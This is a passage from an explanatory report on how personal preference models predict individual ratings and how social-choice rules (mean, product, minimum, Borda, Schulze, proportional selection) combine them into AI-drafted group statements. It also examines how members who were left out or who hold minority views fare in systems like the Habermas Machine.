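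The researchers tested this on data from 42 people who had chosen between pairs of foods. They set aside a small group to serve as new people and gave a GPT-2 model 16 examples of their choices. Accuracy was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. However, participants had also rated every food beforehand, and the model used those ratings to describe the options. The method would be harder to apply to value statements, because response times would also depend on how long the statements are and how fast people read.

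### P-GenRM's written scoring guides

P-GenRM, a language model that Zhang, Lin and colleagues built after their experiments with o3, uses three of a person's past choices to write a scoring guide for the current question. It infers what the person cares about in this situation, sets weights for several criteria and scores each reply against them. When one PRISM user asked for music recommendations, the guide gave most weight to specific suggestions. For a question about moral responsibility, the same user's guide rewarded openness to different views.

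The researchers first trained the model on worked examples written by o3. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for picking the reply the person preferred and for using criteria that matched the person's stated preferences. In a final stage, they added more of the difficult pairs to the training.

On PRISM data, the 8-billion-parameter version of P-GenRM reached 65.32% accuracy, compared with 63.27% for a pooled model of the same size. Three earlier personal models scored between 56.74% and 58.25%, so personalising a model can also reduce its accuracy. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, P-GenRM scored 72.68% and the pooled model 67.21%. P-GenRM used three past choices to reach that score. It scored 59.78% with one choice and 64.62% with two, and adding a fourth didn't improve accuracy.

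P-GenRM can also write several guides for one person and average the scores from those guides with scores from similar users' guides. With 16 guides for the person and eight from similar users, accuracy on PRISM rose to 68.06%. With only the eight from similar users, it fell to 57.65%. For someone in an unseen population, the most similar users would still come from the old population, so their guides might help even less.

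Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested P-GenRM on unfamiliar users with LaMP-QA, a set of questions from the StackExchange websites. The task was to rank six language models by how well their answers suited the users. Averaged over three subjects, P-GenRM's rankings had a correlation of 0.638 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.619 for a much larger Qwen model. With only six models to rank, the correlation for each subject can change only in steps of about 0.057, so the 0.019 lead in the average is equivalent to one step in one subject. Three language models, rather than the users, produced the reference rankings by scoring the answers against a list of each user's needs. Two of those three were also among the six being ranked.

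None of these methods has been tested on real choices by people from an unseen population. Their results also come from different tasks, so the accuracies in the table don't show which method is best.

| Method | What the new person provides | Main result | Who was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | Nine facts, such as age and religion | 63.34%, against 62.42% without them | PRISM users |
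| Value profile (Sorensen and colleagues) | At least two ratings | Over 70% of the useful information in the ratings | New raters from the same datasets |
| Reward features (Barreto and colleagues) | 10 to 90 choices | 80% to 90% when the features were simple | Simulated users |
| In-context adaptation (Sun and colleagues) | 16 choices with response times, and ratings of the foods | 70.5%, against 63.1% without the times | People set aside from the same experiment |
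| P-GenRM | Three choices | 65.32%, against 63.27% for a pooled model | PRISM users |

### Does a stated value profile change the ranking?

A developer might prefer to ask people about their values and give the answers to an existing model. EValueSteer, the benchmark by Ghate and colleagues, tests whether models can use such answers. The researchers took 18 sets of values from respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers more than 100 countries. They paired each set with each of 16 sets of style preferences, such as concise or warm replies, to make 288 artificial users.

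GPT-4o wrote pairs of replies to 24 questions, including whether family is important. In some pairs, the replies expressed different values, and in others they differed only in style. The models tested, which included trained reward models and chatbots acting as judges, had to pick the reply that suited the user's profile. The profile contained about 200 statements of values and four of style.

The best model chose correctly about 75% of the time with the full profile, while accuracy was over 99% with only the relevant statements. A stated profile therefore does change the ranking, but models have trouble finding the relevant statements in it. The 99% depends on how the questions were selected, because the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly with the relevant statements. The gap therefore shows how much the extra statements lowered accuracy on questions that were easy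 without them.

Asking people about the subject at hand avoids much of this problem. Participants in Bakker and colleagues' study wrote an opinion on the same question the statements addressed, so the preference model didn't have to search a long profile. If a developer has only a general survey, selecting the relevant answers first may help. Asking a model to reason before choosing also helped in some cases, raising GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the task was to follow the user's values.

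Style caused a different kind of error. When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, and the instructions didn't say which mattered more, the models favoured style by an average of 33 percentage points. They did so even when the profile contained equal numbers of value and style statements. A developer ranking value statements can reduce this bias by writing them all in the same style and at a similar length.

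Ghate and colleagues worked out the correct answers from the survey respondents' profiles, without asking any respondent to choose between the replies. A Brazilian who says that religion is important in her life may still want secular advice from a chatbot. A model that followed her profile perfectly would rank the replies wrongly for her, and the developer would find out only by asking her to choose.

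## How are predicted ratings combined into a group's choice?

A personal preference model predicts how every member of a group would rate every statement. To choose one statement for the group, a developer needs a rule for combining those predicted ratings, and two reasonable rules can lead to different choices from the same predictions.

### Mean, product and minimum

Bakker and colleagues used a family of welfare functions from economics. If the members rate a statement $u_1, \dots, u_n$, its score for the group is

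$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

where α is zero or more and sets how much extra weight the rule gives to low ratings. When α is 0, the formula is the mean. It breaks down when α is exactly 1, but as α approaches 1 it approaches the nth root of the product, which ranks statements in the same order as the product itself. As α grows without limit, only the lowest rating counts. Economists call the mean rule utilitarian and the minimum rule egalitarian or Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for the arrangement that is best for the worst-off member.

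In this invented example, members A, B and C rate three statements on a seven-point scale. Each rule picks a different statement, shown in bold.

| Statement | A | B | C | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | **5.33** | 98 | 2 |
| S2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.00 | **120** | 4 |
| S3 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.67 | 101.25 | **4.5** |

The exact value of α often doesn't matter. Here S2 wins for every α from about 0.55 to 5.7, so a developer who wants to give low ratings some extra weight, but not all the weight, would nearly always choose S2.

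These ratings are predictions, and the minimum rule is the most sensitive to a mistake in one of them. Suppose C would really rate S3 3.5. The lowest rating for S3 is then 3.5, below the 4 for S2, so the minimum rule has picked the wrong statement. The mean and the product still pick S1 and S2, respectively, because neither had chosen S3 and the correction only lowers its score.

### The constant that pairwise training leaves open

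The scores from a preference model aren't ratings out of seven. Bakker and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of statements rated by the same person, and the training penalty depends only on the difference between that person's two scores. Write $r_i(a)$ for the model's score for person i and statement a. If we add a constant $c_i$ to all of that person's scores, the difference stays the same:

$$\big(r_i(a)+c_i\big)-\big(r_i(b)+c_i\big)=r_i(a)-r_i(b)$$

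Every predicted probability and penalty therefore also stays the same. The ratings don't determine $c_i$, so its value depends on incidental features of training, such as the network's starting weights.

This makes no difference to the mean rule, because

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(r_i(s)+c_i\big)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i(s)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i$$

and the last term is the same for every statement s. It can change what the other two rules choose. If we add 4 to all of C's scores in the example, they become 6, 8 and 8.5. The means all rise by 1.33, so S1 still leads. But the products are now 294, 240 and 191.25, and the minimums are 6, 5 and 4.5. All three rules pick S1, which is C's least favourite, although the model's predictions about which statements C prefers haven't changed at all.

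This could matter more in an unseen population. Suppose a model trained on British ratings gives every statement a lower score when the person's opinion is in Portuguese. In a group of Britons and Brazilians, the minimum rule would treat the Brazilians as the least satisfied members, whatever they thought of the statements. Pairwise accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because it also depends only on differences between one person's scores.

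A weakness of the mean rule is that it gives more weight to people whose choices are easier to predict, because training puts their scores further apart. Suppose the model is 98% sure that one member prefers the first of two statements and 73% sure that each of three others prefers the second. The gap between the two scores is about 4 points for the first member and 1 point for each of the others, so the mean rule picks the first statement, by 4 points to 3, even though the model predicts that three of the four members prefer the second.

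A developer could determine the constants by also training the model to predict whether each person at least somewhat agrees with a statement. The original seven-point ratings contain this information. Comparisons between people would still be rough, since one person's "agree" may be another's "somewhat agree".

### Does the choice of welfare function matter in practice?

Bakker and colleagues tested this by having people rate statements that their system chose using the mean, the product and the minimum in turn. No rule's statements scored best by that rule's own measure, as they should have if the rules worked as intended. In the only comparison that differed reliably from chance, statements chosen by the mean had a higher lowest rating than those chosen by the minimum, the opposite of the intended result.

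The researchers' explanation is that choosing by the mean had already raised the lowest ratings, so all the rules tended to favour the same kind of statement. That would explain why they found so little difference between the rules, but not why the minimum rule did worse on its own measure.

The undetermined constants could explain that, although this is an inference from the mathematics and not a finding of the study. If the constants were partly arbitrary, the minimum rule would sometimes have protected a member who was already content, while the mean rule would have been unaffected.

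Ordinary prediction errors may also have contributed. Suppose each prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If all five members would really rate a draft 5, its lowest predicted rating will average about 3.8, because the lowest prediction is the one with the most negative error. If four members would rate another draft 7 and the fifth would rate it 4, its lowest predicted rating will average almost 4.0. The minimum rule would then choose the second draft slightly more often than not, even though the first draft's lowest true rating is higher.

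### Rules that use only rankings

Adding a constant to a person's scores or widening their spread doesn't change their order, so a rule that uses only the order avoids both problems. The Habermas Machine's simulated election is such a rule.

The number of drafts that take each position is partly an accident, so near-duplicates shouldn't affect the result. When only first choices count, near-duplicates hurt their own side by splitting its vote. Other ranking rules have the opposite problem. The Borda count, for example, gives a statement one point each time a member ranks it above another statement. Suppose three of five members would rather keep the speed limit and two would rather lower it. "Keep" wins by 3 points to 2. If someone then adds a clumsier version of "lower", which everyone ranks just below the original, "keep" gets two points from each of its three supporters, or 6. "Lower"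 gets one point from each of those three people and two from each of the other two, or 7, so it wins even though nobody has changed their mind about the speed limit.

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, avoids both distortions. "Keep" beats each version of "lower" by three votes to two, so it wins no matter how many versions there are.

The method also gives an answer when majorities form a cycle. Suppose three of seven members rank three drafts A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2 and C beats A by 4 to 3. The strength of a victory is the number of members who prefer the winner, and a chain of victories is as strong as the weakest victory in it. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 5, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 4, so A finishes ahead of C. A's direct victory over B also has a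 strength of 5, while B's chain through C to A has a strength of 4, so A finishes ahead of B too and wins.

In the example with statements S1 to S3, A and B both rank S1 first, so S1 wins by majority. A ranking rule ignores the size of the gaps between ratings, so C's rating of 2 counts no more than a 3.9 would, and C gets no special protection. None of these rules protects an excluded member either, because that person's ratings never enter the calculation.

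### The rule hidden in a pooled model

A developer using a personal model has to choose a rule for combining predicted ratings, whereas training a pooled preference model applies one automatically. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that this automatic rule is the Borda count if raters compare every pair of statements equally often, there is unlimited data, and the model can give any statement any score.

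Training with the Bradley-Terry formula converges when each statement's predicted share of wins against the other statements matches its actual share. A statement with a higher score always has a higher predicted share, so the scores rank the statements by the average share of people who prefer each one to the others. This average is the Borda count in another form.

Near-duplicates can therefore distort a pooled model in the same way. In the speed limit example, "keep" wins 60% of its comparisons with each version of "lower". "Lower" wins 40% of its comparisons with "keep" and all of its comparisons with the clumsier version, so its average is 70%. A model trained on these comparisons gives "lower" the higher score, although 60% of people would rather keep the limit. A developer who includes several versions of one position can change the result without intending to. *Enforcing Axioms for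 AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites 2025 work showing that reweighting the training penalty can prevent this distortion.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that an ordinary election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a practically unlimited number of texts and changes as developers collect more data. A statement's Borda count is an average over whichever alternatives the developer happened to include.

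Raters can also sway a Borda count by voting tactically, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. Suppose three raters rank K first, L second and M last, while two rank L first, K second and M last. K wins by 8 points to 7. If the two supporters of L falsely rank K last, K falls to 6 points and L wins. Raters who know how a pooled model works could do the same with their pairwise choices.

Another problem is that the count barely reflects how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students applying to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. With invented numbers, suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain 10. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points, so the mean rule would include the information.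 A pooled model trained on users' choices would learn to leave it out, because 80% of the choices go against it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people simply choose whichever option they prefer, even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the highest average benefit. However, the pooled ranking usually matches the ranking by average benefit if the variation between people is random and has the same distribution for every option. They also concede that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences may be dangerous.

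Their partial remedy is a model that predicts a range of scores for each text. When raters disagree about a text, the range is wide, and a cautious developer can rank texts by the bottom of the range. That is close to a minimum rule, but it doesn't require knowing who gave which rating. The researchers tested it on the HH dataset, in which some raters had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary pooled model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. With the range model, ranking answers by the bottom 1% of each range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. However, the disagreement came mostly from two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the method would protect people with unusual values.

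A personal model doesn't entirely remove the hidden rule. The one Bakker and colleagues built receives only a person's written opinion, so it still pools the ratings of people who wrote similar opinions but wanted different things.

### When everyone's preference loses

The Borda result assumes that the model can give any statement any score. In practice, a model calculates scores from features of the text, so it can't raise one statement without also raising similar ones. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of features and training sets only the weights. They tested training methods against two requirements from the theory of voting:

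- Pareto optimality: if every person prefers a to b, the model must rank a above b.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some set of weights would produce it, the model must produce that ranking.

Ge and colleagues prove that training with the Bradley-Terry formula can violate both requirements, even when the developer knows everyone's complete ranking. The same is true of a broad class of similar training penalties.

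Their proof uses numbers like these. Statement a has the features (2, 1), b has (1, 1) and c has (0, 0). If 60% of people rank them a, b, c and 40% rank them c, b, a, the best-fitting weights are about 0.27 on the first feature and 0 on the second. These weights give a, b and c scores of about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.

Each statement now gets a close variant. The variant of c is slightly lower than c on the first feature and higher on the second by half that amount. The majority prefers this variant to c because they care a great deal about the second feature, and the minority prefers it because they dislike the first. But the variants are so similar to the originals that adding them hardly changes the best-fitting weights. The weight on the second feature stays near zero, so the model ranks c above its variant, even though everyone prefers the variant. The model also fails the majority requirement,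 because different weights would have reproduced the 60% majority's whole ranking.

It is unclear how often this happens in real preference models. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and note that a model with unrestricted scores would always rank a above b if everyone preferred a. A large neural network probably falls between the restricted models they study and an unrestricted one, because training usually adjusts the features as well as the weights. A developer can check for the problem by finding pairs on which all the raters agree and seeing whether the model ranks any of them the other way.

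Training on the majority's choice for each pair, instead of on individual choices, satisfies the majority requirement. Ge and colleagues show that it can still violate Pareto optimality, as can any rule that sets the weights based only on which statement in each pair has the majority. Their own rule meets both requirements. It first counts how many others each statement beats by majority vote. The statement that beats the most others goes first, if some set of weights can put it there without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule fills each later place in the same way.

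*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another algorithm for models of this kind. The algorithm produced fewer violations of the two requirements than Bradley-Terry training, and it works even when each person has judged only some of the statements.

### Protecting the worst-off group

The minimum rule can also guide the training of a language model. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a language model trained with one pooled preference model always serves a group with different preferences less well than another model could. The guaranteed shortfall is larger for groups with more distinctive preferences and for groups that supply a smaller share of the ratings.

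One experiment tested how the relative size of two groups affects a pooled model's accuracy. GPT-4 simulated the raters in both groups, with different instructions for each. When the groups were equal in size, the pooled model predicted their choices with 66.8% accuracy for one group and 70.4% for the other. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 71.6% for the large group and 42.0% for the small one. Guessing would get 50%, so the pooled model predicted the option the small group rejected more often than the one it chose.

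Their method trains a separate preference model for each group, without data on which raters belong to which group. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. In the main experiments, this sorted all the simulated raters correctly by the fourth round. To train the language model, the method repeatedly finds the group with the lowest predicted score and adjusts the language model to raise that score.

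In an early test, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A sentiment classifier represented the majority and a simple rule about length the minority. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the new method produced reviews that were positive and fairly short.

For the larger test, GPT-4 also judged the results. This table shows how often GPT-4, judging from the smaller group's point of view, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

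| Pair of groups | Pooled model, groups in a ratio of 10 to 1 | MaxMin method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| Second | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Third | 45.0% | 55.6% |

The larger group did no worse under the new method, and usually slightly better. Each figure comes from 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of the three differences is conclusive alone, though all three are in the same direction. No real people took part as raters or judges. The simulated groups were also more uniform than real ones, because every member followed the same instructions.

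The undetermined constants are a concern here too, although this is again an inference. Each group has its own preference model trained on pairs, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores would not change how well the model fits that group's choices. The algorithm, as Chakraborty and colleagues state it, compares the groups' average scores directly. A group with a high constant might therefore never count as the worst off, however badly the language model served it. The method also gives every group the same protection whatever its size, so a cluster of three people with unusual tastes could control the training.

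### Writing for the least satisfied member

All the rules so far choose among finished drafts, so even a good rule will select a bad statement if every draft is bad. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Carter Blair and Kate Larson apply the minimum rule while the statement is being written.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To represent each member of the group, the researchers gave a small chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, that member's opinion and measured how likely the model was to write each possible next token. A draft's score for a member depends on the combined probability of its tokens. At every step, the software extends the partial drafts and keeps the four with the best scores for their least satisfied member.

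The researchers measured the results by perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means the model gave each token a probability of about one in four, on average, and a lower perplexity means the text fits the member's opinion better. The least satisfied member's perplexity, averaged over three groups from the Habermas Machine's data, was 2.87 for this search, 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.69 for the Habermas Machine's original statements.

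This doesn't show that real people would prefer the new statements. The same prompted Llama model guided the search and scored the results, so the search had an advantage over any method that optimized something else. The Habermas Machine's statements came from a different language model, and Blair and Larson acknowledge that this may explain why those statements scored poorly. When they compared Llama's probabilities with the ratings of 42 real people, they described the correlation as "still somewhat low". A search that strongly optimizes a weakly correlated score may find statements that get high predicted ratings without appealing to the people being simulated.

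The same work also considers choosing a statement by lottery. Suppose six people accept only statement X and three accept only statement Y. If X has probability p, the product of everyone's chances of getting an acceptable statement is $p^6(1-p)^3$, which is highest when p is 2/3. The product rule therefore gives each side a chance in proportion to its size, while the mean rule would choose X every time. Blair and Larson prove that a lottery chosen this way leaves no subgroup with grounds to object, in the sense that none could use its proportional share of the probability to make some of its members better off and none worse off. Some people will still get a statement they reject, whichever one is drawn.

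### Choosing several statements

If the group can adopt several statements, it can represent both sides without a lottery. Suppose nine people are choosing three statements. Six of them approve of X1, X2 and X3, and the other three approve of Y1, Y2 and Y3. Choosing the three statements with the most approvals would select only X statements. A proportional rule allots one statement for every three people, so the six get two X statements and the three get one Y statement.

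*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to statements that nobody has written yet. Its method needs answers to two kinds of question. One is how much a given person would agree with a given statement, which a personal preference model predicts. The other is which new statement would have the strongest support from r members of a given set of people, meaning that its rth-highest rating in the set is as high as possible. The developer chooses r. Setting r to the size of the set gives the minimum rule, while setting it to 1 means the statement needs to please only one person.

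For nine people and three statements, r is 3. The software finds the statement whose third-highest rating is highest, assigns it to the three people who like it most and sets those people aside. It then repeats the process with the remaining six people, and again with the last three.

Fish and colleagues prove that this treats every large enough group fairly, provided that both questions receive perfect answers. In the example, if three people would all rate some statement at least 6, at least one of them gets a statement they rate 6 or higher. When the software first sets aside one of the three, all of them are still waiting, so a statement that three people rate at least 6 was available. The statement it chose must have been at least as good by that measure, so the person it set aside also rates it 6 or higher. The other two may get statements they rate lower. The guarantee covers every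 statement that anyone could write, not just those on a list.

The researchers tried the method on American views about abortion policy. They collected written opinions from 100 US residents and used a language model to produce five statements. They then recruited 100 other residents, divided them into five equal blocs and matched each bloc with a statement. In this second group, 84 people said their statement represented their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

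This test measured the reactions of real people, unlike the tests of MaxMin-RLHF and the token-by-token search. It also used new people, although they came from the same country and answered about the same topic. The result isn't comparable with the Habermas Machine's, because finding each person a suitable statement among five is much easier than writing one statement that suits everybody. Five statements that represent five views also don't show what a group should do when those views conflict.

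In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) turned the approach into a more practical system called PROSE. It needs only some text about each person and a desired length for the set of statements. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both writes the candidate statements and predicts who would support them. The researchers found that GPT-4o had much more trouble writing a statement for many people at once than predicting one person's support, so PROSE generates many candidates in different ways and keeps the one with the most predicted supporters.

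Generating more candidate statements compensates for weak drafting but not for wrong predictions. If GPT-4o overestimates how many people support a statement, the software will count some people as represented when they aren't, and will stop searching for a statement that suits them.

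## What happens to members whose views were left out?

A group's choice can leave a member out in three ways, and in each she may still receive a statement that begins with "we". The drafting model may write statements without using her opinion. The rule that picks the winner may not count her ratings. Or the system may use her opinion and count her ratings, but predict those ratings badly because nobody from her population supplied training data.

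### Drafting without someone's opinion

Bakker and colleagues print a statement about speed limits that begins, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." The model drafted it from three opinions, but the groups had four or five members, so the "we" presumably included at least one person whose opinion the model never received.

In their main test on familiar topics, the researchers deliberately built some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, to check whether the model was using the opinions at all. A model could get high ratings by writing statements that most British people like, whatever a particular group thinks. If it were doing this, members whose opinions were left out should agree with the statements as much as the other members do.

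For each of these statements, Bakker and colleagues subtracted the excluded members' median agreement rating from the included members' median. The average gap was 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73). The gap in quality ratings was only 0.10 points (−0.05 to 0.25). Excluded members therefore found the statements about as well written as included members did but agreed with them less, which is good evidence that the system was responding to the opinions it received.

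The paper's abstract goes further and says that excluded members were "more likely to dissent". But the analysis measures a gap in median agreement, which can exist without dissent. Someone who rates a statement 5 when the others rate it 6 still somewhat agrees with it.

The average of 0.47 points could also understate the effect in some rounds. In about half the rounds of this test, everyone started on the same side of the question, so a missing opinion may have made little difference. If it made no difference in those rounds, the gap in the other half would average about 0.9 points.

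The result may combine two kinds of exclusion, one from drafting and one from ranking. According to Bakker and colleagues, the software wrote its 16 drafts from "the question and opinions provided" and then picked the one with the highest predicted welfare. This suggests that the ranking also ignored the excluded members, but the paper doesn't say so explicitly. If the ranking did count them, it probably made up for some of what they lost in drafting, and the gap from drafting alone would be larger than the one measured. The analysis doesn't cover the third kind of exclusion, because everyone in the test came from the United Kingdom, like the people who supplied the training ratings.

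People can also be left out of the drafting unintentionally. In the same experiments, if someone missed the five-minute deadline for writing an opinion, the software drafted the statements without them. A time limit like this is hardest on slow typists and people writing in a second language.

### Choosing without someone's ratings

In the earlier example with members A, B and C, leaving out C's ratings makes all three welfare functions choose S1, which C rates 2.

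A developer who knows how many people are missing can work out whether they could have changed the result. Suppose a share e of the group is missing, and a share s of the rest prefer statement a to statement b. Even if all the missing people prefer b, a majority of the whole group still prefers a when

$$s(1-e) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If one person in five is missing, option a needs the support of more than 62.5% of the others. In a group of five with one member missing, the missing vote couldn't overturn a three-to-one win, but it could decide a tie.

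Under the mean rule, only a large lead is safe. The missing fifth member could rate the leading statement 1 and its rival 7, so the leader's average among the other four must be more than 1.5 points higher. The minimum rule is meant to protect the least satisfied member, but it is more sensitive to leaving that member out. Almost no lead is safe under it, because a single rating of 1 can put any statement last.

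The real vote that follows the Habermas Machine's simulated election only partly helps a person whose views were left out of the simulation, because she could vote only on statements that had won the simulated election.

### Counted, but predicted badly

Tessler, Evans and colleagues compare the preference model's predictions to votes. They argue that if the model mispredicts some people's preferences more often than others', the effect is like giving those people a confusing ballot. They expect this to happen to people who belong to under-represented groups, struggle to put their views into words, or write most naturally in non-standard English or another language.

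The loss of influence is easy to calculate. Suppose the model predicts a person's preference between two drafts correctly with probability p. Her simulated vote goes to the draft she prefers with probability p and to the other with probability 1 − p. On average, it moves the result in her favour by

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1 \text{ votes}$$

Her vote is worth 0.48 of a perfectly predicted one at 74% accuracy and 0.28 at 64%. She loses about two-fifths of her influence with this ten-point drop, even though the election gives every predicted ranking equal weight. At 50% she has no influence, and below that her vote tends to count against her. In the MaxMin-RLHF experiment, a pooled model's accuracy for the smaller group of simulated raters fell to 42%, which would make each of their votes worth −0.16.

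Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest several remedies. The system could ask someone a clarifying question when its predictions of her preferences are uncertain, or allow for that uncertainty when it combines the rankings. It could also show people their predicted rankings and let them correct the mistakes. The last idea looks the most useful for an unseen population, because a model can make confident but wrong predictions about people it has no ratings from, and it would then not ask them a question. Correcting 16 predicted ranks takes effort, though, and most of that work would fall on the people whose preferences the model predicts worst.

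The same researchers report that people over 65 were under-represented in the Habermas Machine's training sample. They say that confirming the system works well for particular groups would require targeted tests.

### Minorities in the Habermas Machine

A member can hold a minority view without being excluded. The Habermas Machine uses her opinion and counts her predicted ranking, but the other members can still outvote her at every stage. Tessler and colleagues therefore measured how much of the minority's position remained in the group statements. In the three main experiments, participants started out divided in 803 of the 1,047 rounds.

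The researchers used a text-embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they drew a line between a sentence opposing the proposal, such as "We should not raise taxes", and one supporting it. They placed every opinion and group statement along that line, then calculated which mix of minority and majority opinions best reproduced the position of the group statements.

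The average minority made up 29% of its group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36, with a standard error of 0.03, so the true weight is probably between 0.30 and 0.42. If we put the minority's opinions at 0 and the majority's at 1, this change would move the statement from 0.71 to 0.64. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority's view.

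The minority's proportional weight more likely comes from the drafting model, which receives everyone's opinion, than from the simulated election, since three of five members could elect a draft that was entirely on their side. If so, a person with a minority view may lose more by being left out of the drafting than out of a vote she would have lost anyway.

This measure of position is fairly rough. The positions of people's written opinions on the line correlated at 0.64 with their own ratings of the proposal. The measure also shows which side a text takes but not whose reasons it includes. Outside raters found the machine's statements better than human mediators' at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in whether they included the minority's.

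While the statements moved towards the minority, people's opinions moved more often towards the majority. The original majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the experiment, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Random changes of mind would have enlarged the minority more often, because a majority of four has more people who could switch than a minority of one. In the first experiment, everyone was on the same side in 22.8% of rounds at the start and 38.6% at the end.

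Minority members may have been persuaded or may have given in. Tessler and colleagues ran two relevant checks. In one, 372 people rated one another's opinions without any group statements, and their groups became no less divided. In the other, the researchers found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group had seen and how far its members moved towards the majority. Exposure to the majority's view alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the shift, but neither check shows whether people changed their minds for good reasons.

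The majority didn't always gain, either. In the virtual citizens' assembly, two positions went from minority to majority support. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%, although the evidence for the second shift was weaker.

### Does a high rating mean that people agree?

One of the three people whose opinions went into the speed-limit statement wanted lower limits. The statement calls the current limits appropriate and mentions that person's concerns about fuel and pollution only as things drivers should learn more about. That person might still rate it 5, "somewhat agree", because they support the stricter enforcement it also recommends. If everyone else did the same, the statement would count as having unanimous support. A council that cited this as unanimous support for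 the current limits would misrepresent at least one person. Bakker and colleagues warn of this risk.

Several critics object more broadly to treating agreement as the goal. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but argues that a machine for generating consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement and about moral inclusivity. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe reads Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition for the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, not as the purpose of deliberation. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the approach gives people a secondary role.

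Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, makes the objection testable. People may rank a statement highly because they have worked through their differences, or because the model has produced wording that nobody minds. Because the rankings fit both explanations, Flechtner calls the Habermas Machine's results "underdetermined" but doesn't claim they are wrong.

The proposed test uses the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure from political science. Before and after a discussion, people rate a set of considerations about the issue, typically 20 to 40, and rank a few policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings of the considerations and another between their policy rankings. The smaller the average gap between the two correlations, the higher the index.

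Suppose two people both want lower speed limits, one to reduce pollution and the other to raise money from fines. Their views on policies might correlate at 0.9 but their views on considerations at 0, which lowers the index even though they agree about what to do. Two other people whose views correlate at −0.6 on both don't lower it. They disagree, but their different policies follow from their different reasons. A rise in the index therefore suggests that people have come to connect reasons and policies in a similar way, even if they still want different things.

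Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2024. They argued that a group statement can describe a range of views and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process, a form of "settled disagreement". The shared statement can still inform later proposals even if differences persist.

That is a reasonable defence of trying to write a statement that everyone can endorse, but it requires admitting that a high rating can mean more than one thing. The survey at the end of each round gives some idea of how often people kept their own view: participants said that the final group statement best expressed their current perspective in 66.6% of rounds, and chose their own original opinion in 33.3%. People's positions on the proposals also moved closer together, so the Habermas Machine did more than find acceptable wording. Flechtner's test could show whether their reasons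 also moved closer together, and it would require only some extra survey questions.

Zaghouani proposes giving people a way to object. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and the software would regenerate clauses without particular contributions to see whose had influenced them. That would apply Bakker and colleagues' exclusion analysis to individual clauses. Zaghouani also suggests a score for "erasure", which adds up how poorly a statement covers the important critiques:

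$$\text{erasure} = \sum_x \text{importance}(x)\,\big(1 - \text{similarity of } x \text{ to its closest clause}\big)$$

A critique with an importance of 1 adds 0.6 to the score if its closest clause has a similarity of 0.4. These proposals are untested, and the score can miss disagreement because similarity mostly reflects subject matter. The clause about fuel and pollution would count as covering the opinion of the person who wanted lower limits, even though the statement rejects that person's conclusion.

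### Could an AI representative speak for someone absent?

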